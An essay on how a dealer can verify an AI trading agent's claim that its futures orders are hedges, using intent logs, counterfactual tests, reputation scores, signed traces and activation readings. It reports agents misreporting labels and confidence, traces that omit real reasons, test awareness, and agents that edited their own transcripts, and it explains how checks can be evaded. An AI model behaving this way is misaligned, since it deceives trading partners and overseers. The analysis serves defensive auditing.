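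Hoffman cites no ruling on an AI reasoning trace. The nearest case in the essay is *B2C2 v. Quoine*, a dispute about mistake that involved a deterministic trading program. Because such a program always gives the same output for the same input, the court looked at what its programmer knew. Hoffman's account therefore leaves open how courts will treat a language model's logs.

Companies could settle it by contract. Hoffman drafts a clause under which neither side may rely on any account of why an agent proposed or accepted a term, or use reasoning traces to interpret the agreement. Traces would remain admissible for purposes such as proving fraud or showing that an agent had exceeded its authority. A dealer that gives a discount for HEDGE should be careful about signing this, because it might waive any complaint about the declared reason that earned the discount, unless it could prove fraud.

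### What a dealer can borrow

Several of these tests would work well between agents. An agent can state the quantity and expected date of the fuel purchase in the order itself, so there is no need to allow 35 days. A time stamp then proves that the claim came before the price moved. Before the first trade, the two sides can also agree on how to calculate risk, to prevent the kind of change that halved JPMorgan's figure.

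The dealer can also copy the tax rule and stop giving a discount for the label alone. It could charge every customer the speculator's price and refund $5,000 to any firm that proves it held the futures until it bought the fuel. The contract would make an exception for a firm that sold early because it needed less fuel. A $5,000 refund wouldn't stop a firm from taking a $500,000 profit, but a firm that sold early would at least have paid the speculator's price. The promise would then concern outward conduct, which Gervais and Nay regard as the proper subject of contract law.

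The dealer would still lack information that the official rules rely on heavily. The CFTC can demand a firm's records of its physical purchases and its positions elsewhere, and it can require the firm to add together the accounts it controls. A dealer sees none of this unless the firm agrees to show it. The firm could hold the dealer's 100 contracts until the fuel arrives and collect the refund, but cancel out the hedge by taking an opposite position with another dealer after the price has risen by $5. By itself, the dealer can at most require a signed statement of the firm's total position, which would make a false answer easier to punish if the other trades were discovered.

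## Checks on behaviour, track record and origin of the trace

A firm that sells its futures early can claim afterwards that it never meant to hold them until the fuel purchase, or that its need had already fallen. Such excuses are harder to make if the agent had to record its purpose before the trade, in a log it could not edit.

### Declaring the purpose before the trade

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard format for these statements. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a work in progress that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

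Before each action, the agent submits a declaration with the action it requests, its goal, the basis for its decision and its confidence from 0 to 1. It picks the type of basis from a list that includes INSTRUCTION (someone told it to act) and INFERENCE (it used its own judgement). A program called the enforcement component signs the declaration, adds it to a tamper-evident log (one in which readers can detect later changes) and only then checks whether the company's rules permit the action. After the action, the component compares what the agent requested with what happened. If they differ by even one character, it halts the agent until a person has investigated.

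This would catch an agent that declares a purchase and then makes a sale, but it could miss an order for the wrong quantity. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warn that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still get the units wrong. The fuel agent, for example, could order 100,000 contracts when its firm needs 100,000 barrels. The component compares only the name of the action, and the names in Sato's examples are general ones such as "ProcessPayment", with no amount. If the agent declares "BuyFutures", orders for 100, 250 and 100,000 contracts all match, unless the firm includes the quantity in the name.

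The component doesn't compare the action with the goal. An agent can give its goal as "cover the April fuel", buy 100 contracts that it plans to sell after a $5 rise, and get a perfect match. It then declares the sale before selling, so that step matches too. An auditor who read both entries could notice the contradiction, but the automatic comparison covers one step at a time. Sato acknowledges that a declaration records the stated intent without verifying it, and that a dishonest agent can misreport its reasoning.

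Two of Sato's sample rules would reward misreporting. One permits a payment only if the agent gives INSTRUCTION as its basis, and the other lets an agent close a booking only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.8. An auditor can partly check the first, because the agent must identify where the instruction came from. Nobody verifies the confidence figure, so an agent that is rewarded for closing bookings could learn to write 0.8, just as a trading agent could learn to write HEDGE.

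The firm runs the component, so a dealer also has to ask who controls the signing key. At the lowest of Sato's three levels of security, the agent's own application may manage the key, and a dishonest firm could sign a rewritten entry. At the middle level, a separate process keeps the key out of the agent's reach, which protects the log from the agent but not necessarily from the firm. Sato therefore requires audit records to be registered with an outside service at the two higher levels, and recommends this at the lowest.

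A dealer without access to the log could ask for a digital fingerprint of the entry with each order. This is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if the text is altered. In a dispute, the firm shows the entry and the dealer recalculates the code. If the two codes match, the dealer knows what the agent declared before the trade, but not whether the declaration was true.

### Changing one circumstance at a time

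A tester can find out what an agent's choice depends on by varying the circumstances, as in the planted-hint experiments. A log alone can't show this. Suppose three agents each buy 100 contracts and write HEDGE when their firm needs 100,000 barrels and a forecast predicts a price rise. The tester can tell them apart by comparing their orders when there is only the need, only the forecast, or neither.

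| Agent | Need, rise forecast | Need, no rise forecast | No need, rise forecast | No need, no rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speculator | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hedges only before an expected rise | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same method can expose a plan to sell early. The tester lets the agent buy its contracts, simulates a $5 price rise with the fuel need unchanged, and watches for a sale. One run is not enough, because agents don't always act the same way. If an agent sells early in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will include no early sale, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

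In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied why agents cooperate by inferring what they value from their choices instead of their explanations, an approach economists call revealed preference. They placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulation where each agent earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and was shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models chose between packages that gave different amounts of credit, or different kinds of task, to themselves and to another agent.

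A model may make a generous choice because it cares about the other agent, expects a favour in return or thinks that the two share a goal. To distinguish between these explanations, Perrault and Wilder varied the description of the other agent, the payoffs and whether future partners would see the choice. In one comparison, the other agent always had a copy of everything the model had read so far, but was called either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the model. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a "continuation" 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". Helping either one had the same practical consequences, so they attribute the difference to Sol treating the "continuation" as closer to itself.

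Sol and GLM gave away more credits and more of the tasks they preferred when they learned that future partners would see their choices, so part of their generosity depended on reputation. Fable was generous to nearly every partner in either case. The main exception was an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that agent shut down.

Perrault and Wilder then checked whether the reasons in the models' text matched those suggested by their behaviour. They had the full trace for GLM but at most a reasoning summary for the other two, and they also read each model's stated rationale for its choice. Sol labelled the texts, and the researchers agreed with 90% of the 50 labels they inspected.

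Their method divides a change in behaviour between responses that give the relevant reason and responses that don't. Suppose cooperation rises from 40% to 60% when choices are public. Of 100 public responses, 30 mention reputation, and 27 of those are cooperative. At the old rate, only 12 would have been, so these 30 responses account for 15 of the 20 extra cooperative choices. Of the 70 that don't mention reputation, 33 are cooperative, compared with 28 at the old rate, so they account for the other 5.

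In most settings, most of the change in GLM's behaviour came from responses that gave the reason for it. But GLM also treated the video-game player differently when it allocated preferred tasks, and the reason was not clear from its traces. Sol's text understated or almost entirely omitted several changes in its behaviour. Fable's summaries were more informative in most settings but also missed some changes. Because only GLM's full trace was available, the comparison can't show whether Sol's reasons were missing from its full trace or only from the summaries.

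A dealer usually can't run such a test, because it doesn't control what the firm's agent reads. The firm or an outside tester can, but the test must use the same model and instructions that the agent uses for real trades. An agent may also recognise a test. GLM mentioned that the situation was an evaluation or otherwise artificial in 19% of ordinary runs. It did so in only 46% of runs when the prompt told it that this was an evaluation, so an agent that doesn't mention a test may well have noticed it. Perrault and Wilder add that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour. A fuel test that uses the firm's real order forms and price data would therefore be more convincing than a game about credits.

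### Scoring past labels

A dealer with a record of real trades doesn't need a simulation. To score earlier HEDGE labels, it needs to know how much fuel the firm bought and what the firm held at the time. Here are four quarters of trading by the haulage firm.

| Quarter | Largest price rise | Contracts marked HEDGE | Barrels bought | Contracts held until purchase | Did the label hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
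| 1 | $2 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | $6 | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | No |
| 3 | $1 | 100 | 60,000 | 60 | Yes |
| 4 | $3 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | Yes |

In the third quarter, the firm lost a delivery contract and properly sold the 40 futures it no longer needed. A dealer that saw only the sale would have counted it as a broken promise.

The dealer also needs a starting point for firms it doesn't know. If 60% of orders come from hedgers, it can treat each new firm as if it had already kept three promises out of five. The score is then

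(3 + labels that held up) / (5 + labels checked).

The haulage firm scores 6/9, or 67%. Given the dealer's earlier profit and loss figures, the discount is worth offering only to firms that score above 75%. The haulage firm would need three more good quarters to get back to that level, the same number a new firm would need to reach it.

Even this score is too high, because a firm that planned to sell after a $5 rise would also have held its contracts in the first, third and fourth quarters. The price rose that much only in the second quarter, and the firm sold. The dealer should give most weight to quarters in which the firm had something to gain by breaking its word, although the dealer may have to wait years for enough of them.

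A firm with a bad score can start again under another name. Mao and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one operator creates many identities to manipulate a reputation system. Two companies with the same owner could also trade with each other and report that every promise was kept. A digital signature or a wallet address doesn't prevent this, because it shows which account sent an order but not who controls the account or how its agent operates. The dealer can attach the score to the legal owner instead of the agent, and ignore trades between related companies. It should also restart the score, at least in part, when the firm changes its model or instructions, since the old record belongs to an agent that behaved differently.

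Results also arrive late. A firm that buys three-month futures every week will have placed about 13 orders before the dealer can score the first. If the firm marks them all HEDGE and gets the discount from the start, it can collect $65,000 on false labels before any result comes in. The dealer therefore has good reason to withhold the discount from new firms.

A firm can build a good record on small orders, then use it to get a false label accepted on a large one. The discount is $5,000 on 100 contracts, or $50 a contract. If the firm can start again under a new name, losing its record costs it three discounts, or $15,000, so a false label is profitable on any order above 300 contracts. If the dealer can identify the owner and refuse the discount permanently, the firm loses $20,000 a year, which is worth about $200,000 today at an interest rate of 10%. A false label is then profitable only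 above 4,000 contracts. The dealer can protect itself by capping the size of order that qualifies for the discount.

Any dealer can keep such a score, but only from its own trades with the firm. Mao and colleagues describe proposed standards that would let agents carry their reputation between trading partners on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In early 2026, these standards were still drafts and little used. A shared record would give each dealer more evidence, but it would also make faking a good reputation more valuable.

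### Proving where a trace came from

If a firm sends its agent's trace, the dealer needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. AI agents have already tried to rewrite their own records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

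A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The provider would calculate a code from the trace and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could check it. The check would fail if even one character had changed. The signature is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the secret key, so the provider should hold it rather than the firm.

Attested hardware can provide similar proof when a firm runs the model itself. The processor runs a program in an isolated area and issues a signed report that identifies the program. Sato's highest security level uses this method for the enforcement component, with a signing key that works only inside the isolated area. The same method could show that a particular downloadable model wrote a trace, if the report also identified the model.

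Neither method shows that the trace is faithful. The models that followed planted hints without mentioning them wrote genuine, unedited traces, and a provider could have signed every one. Attested hardware also doesn't show whether the firm gave its agent true information. If the prompt falsely states that the firm needs 100,000 barrels of fuel, the agent may reason honestly from that number.

A firm can also mislead a dealer with genuine signatures. It could attach last quarter's trace to this quarter's order, which is known as a replay. Sato guards against this by tying each declaration to one session and numbering its steps. The firm could also run its agent several times and send only the trace it likes best. If a speculating agent writes a trace that sounds like hedging in 20% of runs, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one such trace. To prevent this, the provider would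 have to report how many times the firm ran the agent for that order. The provider should also sign the instructions, because otherwise the firm could tell its agent to write like a hedger.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The tool in the prisoner's dilemma study turned a model's internal numbers, called activations, into lists of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn them into full descriptions. They train one copy of the model under study to describe a set of activations in ordinary language, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A closer reconstruction earns a greater reward, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score badly.

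This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training progressed. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the readings showed such awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned it in writing. But the readings also showed awareness about 4% of the time in ordinary use, where there was no test to notice, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence on its own.

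Suppose that a dealer receives 1,000 HEDGE orders, that 100 of them hide a plan to sell early, and that a reading detects half of those but also wrongly flags 4% of the honest orders. It would flag 50 dishonest orders and 36 honest ones, so 42% of the flags would be wrong, and it would miss the other 50 dishonest orders. The flags would help the dealer choose which orders to audit, but they would not be enough to refuse a discount without further evidence.

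In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also reports that readings of a model's internals can catch problems that other monitoring misses but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

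A dealer generally can't take these readings because they require access to the model's internals. The provider has that access, and so does a firm that runs a downloadable model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for several such models. Outside investigators may lack access even after a serious incident. Henry notes that METR spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the main model involved or examine its activations. The investigators relied mostly on what the agents had written.

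A provider could offer to examine each trade and send the dealer a signed verdict. The dealer would have to trust a company that earns money from the firm whose agent it is judging. If the provider also trained its models to pass the examination, they might learn to conceal their plans from it, as Pachocki fears they would with supervised traces. An examination on the day of the trade also can't detect a decision to sell that the agent makes later.

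### Matching the check to the deception

The table includes the audits of company records discussed earlier, because for simple false labels they remain the most direct check.

| Form of gaming | Most useful check | Who can run it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing HEDGE with no fuel to buy | Audit of invoices and supply contracts | Dealer, if the firm shows its records | The records are false or out of date |
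| Buying 250 contracts for a need of 100,000 barrels | Comparison of the total position with the need | Dealer, with the firm's cooperation; regulator | The firm leaves out trades with other dealers |
| Hedging only before an expected price rise | Test that changes the forecast | Firm or outside tester | The agent recognises the test |
| Making a vague or narrow claim | Declaration of quantity, date and total position before the trade | Dealer can require it | The declaration is precise but false |
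| Selling early after a price rise | Record of what the firm did after earlier rises; simulated price rise | Dealer for the record; firm or tester for the simulation | The firm changes its name, or the agent changes its plan |
| Citing a true fact that didn't affect the order | Test that removes the fact; internal reading | Firm or tester for the test; provider for the reading | The test is unrealistic, or the reading is wrong |
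| Editing a trace or choosing the best of several | Signature on every run, with the number of runs | Provider signs; dealer verifies | The trace is genuine but leaves out the real reason |
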